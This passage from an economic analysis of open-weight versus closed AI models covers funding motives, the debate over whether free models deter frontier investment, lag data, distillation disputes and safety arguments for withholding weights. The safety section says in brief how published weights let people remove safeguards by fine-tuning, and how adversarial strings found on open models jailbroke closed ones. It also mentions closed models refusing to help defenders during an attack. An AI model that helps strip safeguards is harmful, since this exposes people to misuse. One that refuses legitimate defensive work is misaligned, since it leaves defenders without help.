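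A threshold of 0.5 with a very large penalty does lead the developer to open the strong model. The specialist gains 0.035, but the developer loses 0.38. Qiu and colleagues describe such rules as a transfer that encourages innovation by specialists. That is true of final performance, but in this example most of what the developer loses goes into release work, so nobody else receives it.

The case for regulating weak models depends on the assumed size of that release cost, which a regulator would need to check. Copying a file is almost free, and it is debatable whether documentation and safety work cost as much as the formula assumes. If the term α₀ω were zero and the players split revenue about evenly, the developer of the weak model would partly open it without any rule, but the strong model would still stay closed.

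The paper's formula for the smallest effective penalty, θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁, can also give too high a figure. It uses the same final performance whether or not the developer opens the model, although only an open model attracts the specialist's improvements. For the weak model, the formula gives 0.195, but comparing the two payoffs directly gives a little over 0.03, and 0.05 is enough in the paper's own example.

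### What the game leaves out

In this game, the developer has already paid for training when it decides whether to publish the weights, so the cost of compute that is supposed to explain closed models does not affect the decision. The developer keeps a strong model closed because it can earn a lot from it.

The game also has no competing developer. Performance is an absolute number, but in the market a model earns a premium only while it is ahead of others. In 2025, when nobody else had a model as good as K3, a developer with one would have had a reason to keep its weights secret. The game also leaves out time, so the developer cannot sell access first and publish later. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore safety risks and that firms may not bargain as the theory predicts. They treat openness as the developer's choice, whereas an earlier model by Xu and colleagues imposed it from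 outside.

Complements enter the analysis only through ε, which is an awkward fit. At an even split of revenue, fully opening the strong model matches keeping it closed only when ε is about 1, meaning the indirect benefits are as large as all the revenue the model generates. Benefits that large are implausible if they come from reputation, but may be plausible for a chip maker.

As evidence, the paper compares 15 models and finds that the better-rated ones have a larger share of their components closed, but the pattern is loose. Meta published Llama 3's weights, yet 80% of its components were closed, compared with 82% for GPT-4, which was rated slightly lower. In a second comparison, closed models score higher than open ones on a test of general knowledge, but the paper lists Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 as closed even though Alibaba and Google published their weights.

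Jamison and Yu studied 95 open-weight models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI released between July 2023 and October 2025. More open models tended to have more developers building on them, but the effect shrank as models improved and turned negative at an intelligence score of about 0.43. The median score was 0.17 and the highest was 0.58. One possible reason for the decline is that few outsiders have the machines to run a very large model. Jamison and Yu also estimate that the short-run benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, and conclude that companies publish weights to get better models and more users later.

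That conclusion depends on their method. They assume that each company chose the most profitable degree of openness, and they set the costs to fit that assumption. They then attribute any openness that present benefits don't explain to long-run value. A subsidy, a political motive or a mistake would therefore look like long-run value too.

### Who pays for the models that companies publish

Volunteers write much of the world's open-source software, but they cannot provide the data centres that open models need. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) asks where the money for open models will come from and suspects that nearly everyone in the debate is arguing from self-interest. Artzi is a professor at Cornell and discloses a second job at Google DeepMind.

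Meta gets its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Free models could also help Meta by encouraging outsiders to improve technology it uses in its own apps. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* adds that such models can weaken competitors that depend on selling access.

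In 2024 this argument held even near the frontier. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 0.845 on the general-knowledge test in Qiu and colleagues' data, against 0.843 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama 4 was a disappointment in 2025. By that December, according to the Bloomberg report, Zuckerberg had shifted Meta's attention to models it could sell, and managers had told some staff to stop talking publicly about open source while the company reconsidered it. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. At first hardly anyone could use it outside Meta's own apps, which made it more closed than its rivals' paid models, as Fortune (2026) observed. Meta opened a paid API with the next version and charged a fraction of its competitors' prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that advertising revenue can subsidise such prices.

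Four months after the launch, Meta partly reversed course. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models". On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names several companies that hosted it from the first day.

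Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, days earlier and wants to keep it proprietary. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training, and version 1.3 was already out. In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which gives Meta a good reason to publish an older model and sell its newest one.

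Meta's products explain these changes better than rising costs do. The company had a product to sell in 2026 and, by October, a better one to replace it. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion and expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, most of which it had already committed to when it returned to open weights. Politics may also have contributed. Nolan (2026) suggests that open models set Meta apart from its competitors and give it an argument for government support.

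OpenAI sells access to its closed flagship models and publishes the weights of weaker ones under the name gpt-oss. Subscriptions and API fees pay for both. Alderson ranks gpt-oss somewhat behind the Chinese open-weight models, so customers who would be satisfied with it could already get something as good for free. Publishing it therefore put very little of OpenAI's revenue at risk. OpenAI is one example of the pattern that Qiu and colleagues' game predicts.

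**Alibaba** offers free Qwen models that advertise its cloud business, where customers can pay to run Qwen instead of managing it themselves. Interconnected reports that Alibaba has also tried keeping the most advanced Qwen model exclusive to its cloud, which brings in revenue and gets users accustomed to the platform.

**DeepSeek** has no such business. It sells access to its models through its own API, and its licences let any other company sell access to them without paying DeepSeek. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that financed its early work, so at first it did not have to recover its costs from customers. Artzi doubts that outsiders can tell how far Chinese developers depend on state subsidies.

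**Moonshot** is the hardest case for the cost argument, because it published its best model. K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, about three points behind the leader, according to Wing. The company has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on, and Interconnected describes it as preparing to go public. However, it offered K3 only on its own platform for 11 days before publishing the weights. During that time, so many people tried to sign up that it had to turn new customers away.

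Moonshot lacked the machines to serve everyone who wanted to pay for K3, so keeping the model closed would have earned it less than the model's quality suggests. Under K3's licence, Moonshot can earn money from companies that have the machines. Any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected expects these agreements to include a share of the revenue, which may be one reason hosts were charging no less than Moonshot. It also warns that the US government could restrict such contracts more easily than free downloads.

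Meta has put a similar clause in the licence for Muse Spark Open. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million of revenue a month, while Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives it as $20 million over 12 months. The large cloud companies' revenue is far above either limit.

**Nvidia** publishes its own models, called Nemotron, and funds them with its chip profits. It does not need anyone to choose Nemotron, because free models help sell its chips no matter who trained them. Artzi also sees a defensive benefit, because when many small companies train and run models, none of them is large enough to design its own chips, as Google does. Nvidia therefore gains from weakening the closed developers' hold on the market, even though they are among its biggest customers.

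### When expensive compute leads to closed weights

Publishing the weights of a finished model loses the developer some sales of access, but it can raise profits on complementary products and bring in useful work from outsiders. The developer gains if those benefits are worth more than the lost sales. By then it has already paid for training, so that cost matters only to the earlier decision to train the model, which makes sense if the better of the two plans is expected to cover it.

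A company whose only large source of income is selling access to its models usually has to keep an expensive frontier model closed. Anthropic could not have funded its 2026 research on the margins of an open-model host, and no investor would have lent it the money on that plan. The pressure to stay closed is strongest during the sales window. After that, publishing the weights risks only L, the term in the payback formula for the income a model earns once rivals have caught up. L may be close to zero if an equally good model is already free, but the developer still has to consider whether its old model, now free, would take customers from its new one.

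The link is much weaker when a company's money comes from advertisers, cloud customers, chip buyers or a government. Such a company can afford to publish its weights but may still choose not to. Meta had advertising income both when it gave Llama away and when it kept Muse Spark closed.

A shortage of machines to serve customers can also push a developer towards publishing its weights. Similarly, in Qiu and colleagues' game, developers of weak models are more likely to open them fully as running costs rise, leaving those costs to the users. Moonshot's choice to publish K3 is easier to understand as a response to these pressures than as indifference to what the model cost.

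Licences like Moonshot's and Meta's are an attempt to publish the weights and still charge the companies that profit most from them. Alderson sees terms generally getting stricter, with DeepSeek as an exception. Higher training costs would give other publishers a reason to tighten their terms too. It is unclear how much money the clauses will raise. Lambert notes that no court has tested Meta's licence, expects many users to ignore it, and thinks Meta will pursue only the worst violations.

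## Testing whether free models deter investment in the frontier

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and ranked above it on Arena's text leaderboard, where people compare answers from unnamed models. K3 also beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Anyone deciding whether to fund the next frontier model now had to consider that a rival might soon give away a model almost as good.

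### Ball's argument that open weights slow the frontier

In June, Dean Ball argued that delays shorten a model's sales window. In a post on X on 17 July, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, he turned to the open-weight models that end that window. He called them "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending, chiefly on chips and data centres. Ball was by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which stands to lose sales to free models.

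The post gives the conclusion and little of the reasoning. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, filled in the mechanism in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, reported how Ball clarified the claim when others challenged it. Put together, the argument has six steps:

1. A developer spends heavily to train a model that is better than any other.
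2. Within months, another developer publishes the weights of a model about as good.
3. Rival hosts sell the free model for little more than it costs to run, so the first developer has to cut its own price or lose customers.
4. Lower margins leave that developer with less profit to put into its next model.
5. Investors expect lower profits in future, so they value the company less and supply less capital.
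6. The next training run is smaller or later, or never happens.

Steps 3 and 4 can do a lot of damage. Based on Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, a 20% price cut with no change in volume would have lengthened the payback time from about 24 weeks to about 31, even if partner fees and marketing had fallen in line with revenue.

Ball also described a possible end state, "full AI communism", in which governments have to pay for frontier models because private investors cannot profit from them. While Ball was working at the White House, supposed enthusiasts for fast progress lobbied Ball for a federal data centre costing at least $10 billion, where startups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

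The claim is only about how fast the best models improve. Ball accepts that open models spread AI to users about as quickly as closed ones do. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that wider use is also progress, but that objection concerns what counts as acceleration and does not affect the claim about investment. Lambert thinks Ball is right about investment and welcomes the result, because slower progress at the frontier gives society more time to deal with new capabilities and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Lambert does not expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

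Ball argues that free models reduce frontier investment but doesn't estimate by how much. The argument would hold even if they reduced spending by only 2%, which wouldn't require a change in policy. Step 3 is also less certain than it looks. As Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, running a model costs money even when its weights are free. Ball found K3 "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run.

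Step 2 holds only if someone keeps funding the free models. Ball suggests that Chinese companies publish weights partly because they are behind and few people would pay for second-best models from China. If so, a Chinese developer that took the lead would have good reason to stop publishing its weights, and the supply of free models near the frontier would shrink.

### Stout's reply

Kristian Stout (2026) answered Ball six days later in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on a law-and-economics blog. Stout's main example is Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows and macOS do. Companies kept investing in software, building Android and much of the cloud business on top of Linux, and profits moved to data, distribution and applications. Free models could likewise raise demand for their complements.

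Stout then argues that Ball cannot hold both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will wipe out the investment needed to reach it. If customers keep paying for the best models, free substitutes are little threat, and if they switch, they have decided that the best models are not worth the extra money, which is ordinary competition.

The Linux example shows that people can profit after software becomes free, but it doesn't show who would pay for a frontier training run. Programmers can improve Linux a little at a time, whereas a training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before there is a model to improve. Profits that move to applications will fund frontier models only if application companies train the models themselves or pay enough to the companies that do. Nvidia and Meta fund models from other income, but neither had published one as strong as K3 when Stout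 wrote.

The dilemma leaves out timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $3 billion to develop and would be worth $10 billion to customers, spread evenly over two years. If a free equivalent appears after four months, the developer can collect at most about $1.7 billion. Customers would have gained from the model, but an investor who foresaw the free version would not have funded it. Customers who later switch are choosing between two models that already exist, so their choice is weak evidence about whether the next one is worth developing.

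Stout thinks a trade complaint against Chinese models is more plausible than Ball's broader claim. A state-backed company may sell below cost to damage another country's industry, which trade lawyers call dumping. But predatory pricing is usually profitable only if the seller can recoup its losses by raising prices later, and Stout finds it hard to see how a company could do that after giving the weights away.

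This argument uses a test from competition law. Under anti-dumping law, a complainant must show that a foreign company sells below its home price or its costs and that this injures domestic producers, but not that the company can recoup the money it gives up. A developer can also recoup that money by attracting users with free weights and keeping its next model closed, or by charging the companies that host its models, as Moonshot's licence allows. Lambert believes Chinese economic officials expect profits to come after adoption, as they did in cars and solar panels. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla counts as the first increase in list price for an open model. Stout is right that this power to raise prices is limited, because customers can move to another host of the same weights.

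Both arguments depend on how long a closed model stays ahead and how much customers will pay for that lead, and there are measurements of each.

### How many months closed models stay ahead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates for other dates and skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate for cyber capabilities (attacking and defending computer systems). For earlier years, Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) measures how many weeks passed before an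 open model equalled the best closed one on a test of graduate-level science.

| Who measured it | Skill | Period | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Science questions | First half of 2024 | 27 weeks |
| Nagle and Yue | Science questions | Second half of 2024 | 17 weeks |
| Nagle and Yue | Science questions | First half of 2025 | 13 weeks |
| Epoch AI | Overall index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
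| Epoch AI | Overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | Cyber | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap roughly halved between early 2024 and early 2025 and then stopped shrinking. K3 may have narrowed it again. Lambert thought in July that the gap had fallen to between three and five months, and Mozilla found a five-point difference on Epoch's index on 1 September. But thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on that index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so the release may have been less of a break from the trend than it looked.

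Closed models also keep a longer lead than the average in some kinds of work. Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3 on a test of professional knowledge work, according to Mozilla. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Step 2 of Ball's argument is therefore broadly right, but the delay is about four months overall and longer for some of the tasks that businesses might pay most for.

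### What customers pay for the lead

A fixed level of capability loses its value quickly. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. (Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft and a third for Amazon.) By late 2025, the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold. Mozilla's measure, the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or nearly 9% a month. The two figures differ because they track different levels of capability, but both suggest that a developer that stopped improving its models would soon be unable to charge a premium.

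Yet the average price that customers paid per token stayed about the same. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as demand for better models, with customers moving on to new capabilities as old ones became cheap. They also found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of equal measured intelligence, but open models' share of tokens never reached 30%.

A developer that has to cut prices is unlikely to recover the lost profit through greater use. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one. When a host cut the price of a model by 1%, use of its version rose by slightly more than 1%. If a developer's customers responded in the same way, a price cut would leave revenue almost unchanged while raising the cost of serving them. This supports Ball's fourth step, if free models do force the price cut.

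In an SSRN working paper, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue looked for that pressure in OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. The data cover a little under 1% of the market. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, and Yue is at Georgia Tech. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. The open models scored about 90% as well as the closed ones on the science test but handled only about 20% of tokens and took 4% of revenue.

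Price and test scores do not explain why open models are used less than closed ones. In a regression that held both constant, open models were used between 63% and 88% less, although the estimates lost statistical significance when Nagle and Yue let the effect of openness vary with test scores. They then simulated what would happen if customers left every closed model that was both more expensive and lower-scoring than some open model. Average prices would have fallen by about 70% and scores would have risen by about 14%. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving would have been $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

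The simulation treats switching as free. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle told Eastwood that companies build a system around one closed model and that moving the system to another model can be costly. Security and reliability may also matter to them. The $24.8 billion is best understood as the value customers place on everything the tests leave out, plus whatever they lose through habit or ignorance.

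The reverse simulation is more useful for testing Ball's argument. In it, users of open models would have spent between $350 million and $1.23 billion more on closed ones if open models had not existed, in a market of about $35 billion. Free models therefore diverted at most a few per cent of revenue in 2025. This excludes any price cuts closed developers made to keep customers, which Nagle and Yue think likely but could not measure.

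By mid-2026 open models had far more of the work. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that sends business software's requests to many developers' models, so it gains when customers want to mix them. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), its August report, gives these shares:

| | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, April | 11% | under 4% |
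| Open-weight models, June | 29% | under 4% |
| Open-weight models, July | 36% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic, July | 30% | 65% |

The average token from an open-weight model cost about a sixth as much as the average token from other models. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average of all other developers' tokens, up from 3.4 times in June. The gateway's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so technical lock-in explains that premium poorly, although they may still have to rewrite and retest their instructions.

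K3 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, accounted for all of the July rise in open models' share of spending. They cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and replaced closed models for some work. The four largest frontier developers' combined share of spending fell to 89%, after seven months at 93% or more. But total spending rose 37% that month, so their sales through the gateway still grew by more than a fifth.

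Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, so nearly all of K3's July sales were of hosted access at a price Moonshot set. Those sales are evidence of how a cheaper rival affects closed developers. The effect of free copies would appear later, and Vercel's figures would miss much of it. The figures cover four open-weight developers that serve their own models, but exclude other hosts and companies that run the weights themselves. They are also based on list prices, so they don't reflect discounts.

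As of that July, customers still paid a premium for the best models, but it had largely disappeared for routine work, where price competition was fierce and much less money was at stake.

### Capital spending after R1 and K3

If investors reason as Ball expects, spending should fall short of its earlier path after a strong free model is released. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and on 27 January Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that the loss was attributed to R1. Spending on AI infrastructure did not fall with Nvidia's shares. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for such spending in 2025, more than 1% of US output. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 1 June 2026 that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, had quadrupled since GPT-4's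 release in March 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

R1 was a weak test of whether free models deter investment in the frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and Z.ai's later GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Total capital spending is also an imprecise measure, because free models need chips and data centres too. Cheaper AI could increase spending on machines that serve customers while spending on frontier training falls. Ball's claim is about spending on frontier training, which few companies report separately.

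K3 is a better test, but its effect on investment is not yet known. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared the two releases the day after K3's launch. If other companies reserve compute as far ahead as Anthropic does, most spending in the second half of 2026 was decided before K3 existed. Orders for machines due from mid-2027 would be more informative.

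Share sales respond faster. Anthropic went public four months after K3 appeared, and the investors who bought its shares evidently still expected closed frontier models to make money. They might have paid more without K3, but no one can observe that price. This kind of evidence can rule out a collapse in funding but not a modest reduction.

### What bond markets did around open and closed releases

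Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University who also advises a Microsoft institute, tried to infer investors' beliefs from bond yields, the annual returns that bonds offer at their current prices. His study extends earlier work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US yields fell around the releases of AI models, most of them closed.

Björkegren took 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed, and followed yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 days after. Because many of these windows overlap, a simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effects of different models. The regression therefore splits each day's change in yield into parts:

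change on day t = μ + Σ α(s) + Σ β(s) + noise

Here μ is the ordinary daily trend. The first sum has one term for every open release whose window includes day t, and the second has one for every such closed release. The number s is how many business days day t falls after the release, and it is negative if day t comes before. Adding up α(s) from day −15 to day 15 gives the total movement around an open release, and adding up β(s) does the same for a closed one.

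Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The difference was 27 to 30 basis points, and one this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if both kinds of release had the same effect. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, and was indistinguishable from the trend in some robustness checks. Neither a model's test score nor its distance from the frontier explained the difference between open and closed releases. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no clear difference.

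This is ambiguous evidence for Ball's view. Investors seem to think open and closed releases mean different things for the economy, but the direction in which yields move doesn't show what they expect. Yields can rise because companies want to borrow more, and Björkegren suggests that open models may lead a wider range of firms to invest in AI of their own. That would mean more investment overall, but from different companies. Investors might instead expect faster growth or greater danger after an open release. Release dates might also coincide with other news.

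Share prices bear more directly on Ball's claim, but the evidence from them is weak. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, the difference turned slightly positive for Google and Amazon, and many estimates were too noisy to distinguish from zero. The sample ends almost a year before K3.

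### Distillation and the dispute over K3

Developers choose whether to publish their weights, but distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a rival benefit from a closed developer's spending without that developer's consent. The rival is a free-rider because it pays for each answer but not for the research that made the answers good. At 16 cents each, the price of the contract analysis described earlier, 3.4 million answers would cost about $540,000, roughly a thousandth of the estimated cost of one 2025 training run. The rival still has to train a capable base model, so distillation saves it only part of the cost of such a run.

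The figure of 3.4 million comes from Anthropic's first public accusation. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had broken its terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). The Decoder lists more than 13 million requests for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fortune (2026) reported the charge alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had accused it of downloading pirated books for training.

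The dispute reached governments after K3's release. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the US had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he described an internal platform that switched between several means of access to avoid detection, and accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

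The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in September Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, presenting the answers as Kimi's, and later using them for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi of similar conduct.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the July accusations as baseless and called them a double standard, saying it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The timing counts against the strongest version of the charge. Fable 5 came out in June, but export controls made it unavailable for about three weeks,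 so customers could use it for less than a month before K3 came out. Moonshot could not have built a model of that size from scratch in that time, though it could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, or answers from older Claude models much earlier.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot says changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Lambert concluded that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Ball, who had more reason than most to blame copying, did not think it could explain K3's performance.

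Anthropic's account data are fairly specific evidence of unauthorised access, although they come from a competitor. The evidence that this access contributed much to K3 is weaker. A model may call itself Claude because its training data included Claude's answers from elsewhere on the internet, and counts of accounts and requests don't measure how much a model learned from the responses.

Stout accepts that industrial-scale distillation is a real problem but regards it as a failure of API security. The company selling access can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can, so it can stop the copying most easily. Restricting open-weight models instead would protect closed developers from the consequences of their own weak security. This argument is convincing about copying, although one seller would struggle to trace fake accounts spread across several cloud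 companies.

Better security would help investors in closed models only if K3 gained much of its ability from Claude's answers. In that case, free models also depend on the frontier spending they are supposed to deter, and their progress would slow if that spending stopped. If Lambert and Ball are right that K3 gained little from Claude, Moonshot came close to the frontier with far less capital, and closed developers would face much the same competition even if nobody copied their models' answers again.

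## Telling safety reasons for withholding a model from commercial ones

Competition from free models gives a developer a business reason to keep its weights private. The developer may also believe that publishing them would be dangerous. Both reasons lead to the same decision, and a company can sincerely hold both, so its announcement rarely shows how much each one counted.

### The safety case of 2023 and the evidence since

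In 2023, the year OpenAI launched GPT-4, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out the safety case for withholding models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought open publication had done more good than harm until then, but warned that models they expected soon might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

One safety argument for withholding a model's weights is that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are filters in the code that runs the model, and users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its filter by deleting a single line. Other safeguards come from training, and fine-tuning can undo them or add a dangerous skill. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the customer's training data first, but it can't do this once the weights are public. Published weights can also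 help people attack closed models. Researchers used two open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the method also worked against GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

Publication is also permanent. A developer that discovers a flaw can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. People have a reason to update ordinary software because updates usually improve it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

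The last part of the argument is whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it usually helps defenders, because attackers would probably have found the flaws anyway and patches are easy to write and distribute. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that the balance would shift towards attackers as AI models became more capable, and Seger and colleagues later agreed. Faults in a model are hard to trace, and repairs are often partial. The conclusion remained tentative because the balance depends on the model and on what people use it for.

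A company can accept every step of this argument and still sell hosted access to everyone.

Since then, Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek's R1 has shown how easily outsiders can change a published model's behaviour. The capabilities that Seger and colleagues feared have also begun to appear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks that exploited them by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time; before April 2025, no model could complete them. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* concluded that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied.

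The most thorough public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model can attack a known flaw, and the evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline and 262% more in May, but Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI still expected general access to such a model to force companies to patch their software much faster.

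In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that progress was now limited by how fast these could be checked, disclosed and fixed. Such slow repairs support the argument that defenders need a head start. They are weaker support for withholding a model indefinitely, since open-weight models were only six or seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks in October. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM, during an attack because closed models had refused to help.

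### Five checks

An outsider can compare what a company did with what safety and commercial motives would each have led it to do. It helps to first separate the decisions to keep the weights private, to limit who can buy hosted access, and to keep technical details secret, because a danger that justifies one may not justify the others.

1. Does the company forgo revenue? Giving up sales is evidence that a company takes a danger seriously, unless it expects to earn more later. Keeping the weights private is poor evidence, because a company that sells access would usually do that anyway.
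2. Does it still sell the model, by subscription or by the token? If anyone can buy access, the company has judged the model safe enough for the public with its safeguards on. Its safety reason can then cover only what customers don't get, such as the weights.
3. Do outside researchers get access? They can test whether the danger exists, which makes it harder to exaggerate.
4. Did the company write down its standard for release beforehand? A standard written in advance is harder to bend when a delay becomes expensive.
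5. Does release follow when a rival catches up? A company afraid of losing customers will release its model then, even if the danger remains. But a company that cares only about safety might do the same, because withholding a model prevents little harm once people can get the same abilities elsewhere. It therefore matters how the rival released its model. Published weights remove most of the benefit of holding back, whereas a rival's well-guarded service does not.

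| Check | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue forgone | None; OpenAI had no product | Probably little | Probably little | Some, for nine weeks |
| Still on sale | No | Yes, through an API | Yes, by subscription and API | Only to selected partners |
| Outside researchers | Selected institutions had the full model | Hosted access by application | Tested it before release, without the technical details | Government and other outside testers |
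| Standard written beforehand | No | No | No | No |
| Release after a rival caught up | Yes, though OpenAI said it was following a plan | Weights stayed private | Details stayed secret | No; Anthropic was still ahead |

### OpenAI's three decisions

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 and cited "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding it. OpenAI published a version 8% as large instead. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI switched to a "staged release" in May, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected research institutions studied the full model. In August, OpenAI reported that it had found no malicious use of the versions already available. It also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

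OpenAI published the full model in November. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August but said it was continuing its "original staged release plan". That plan dated from May, three months after OpenAI first refused to publish the model. OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published, but had set no threshold for any particular model.

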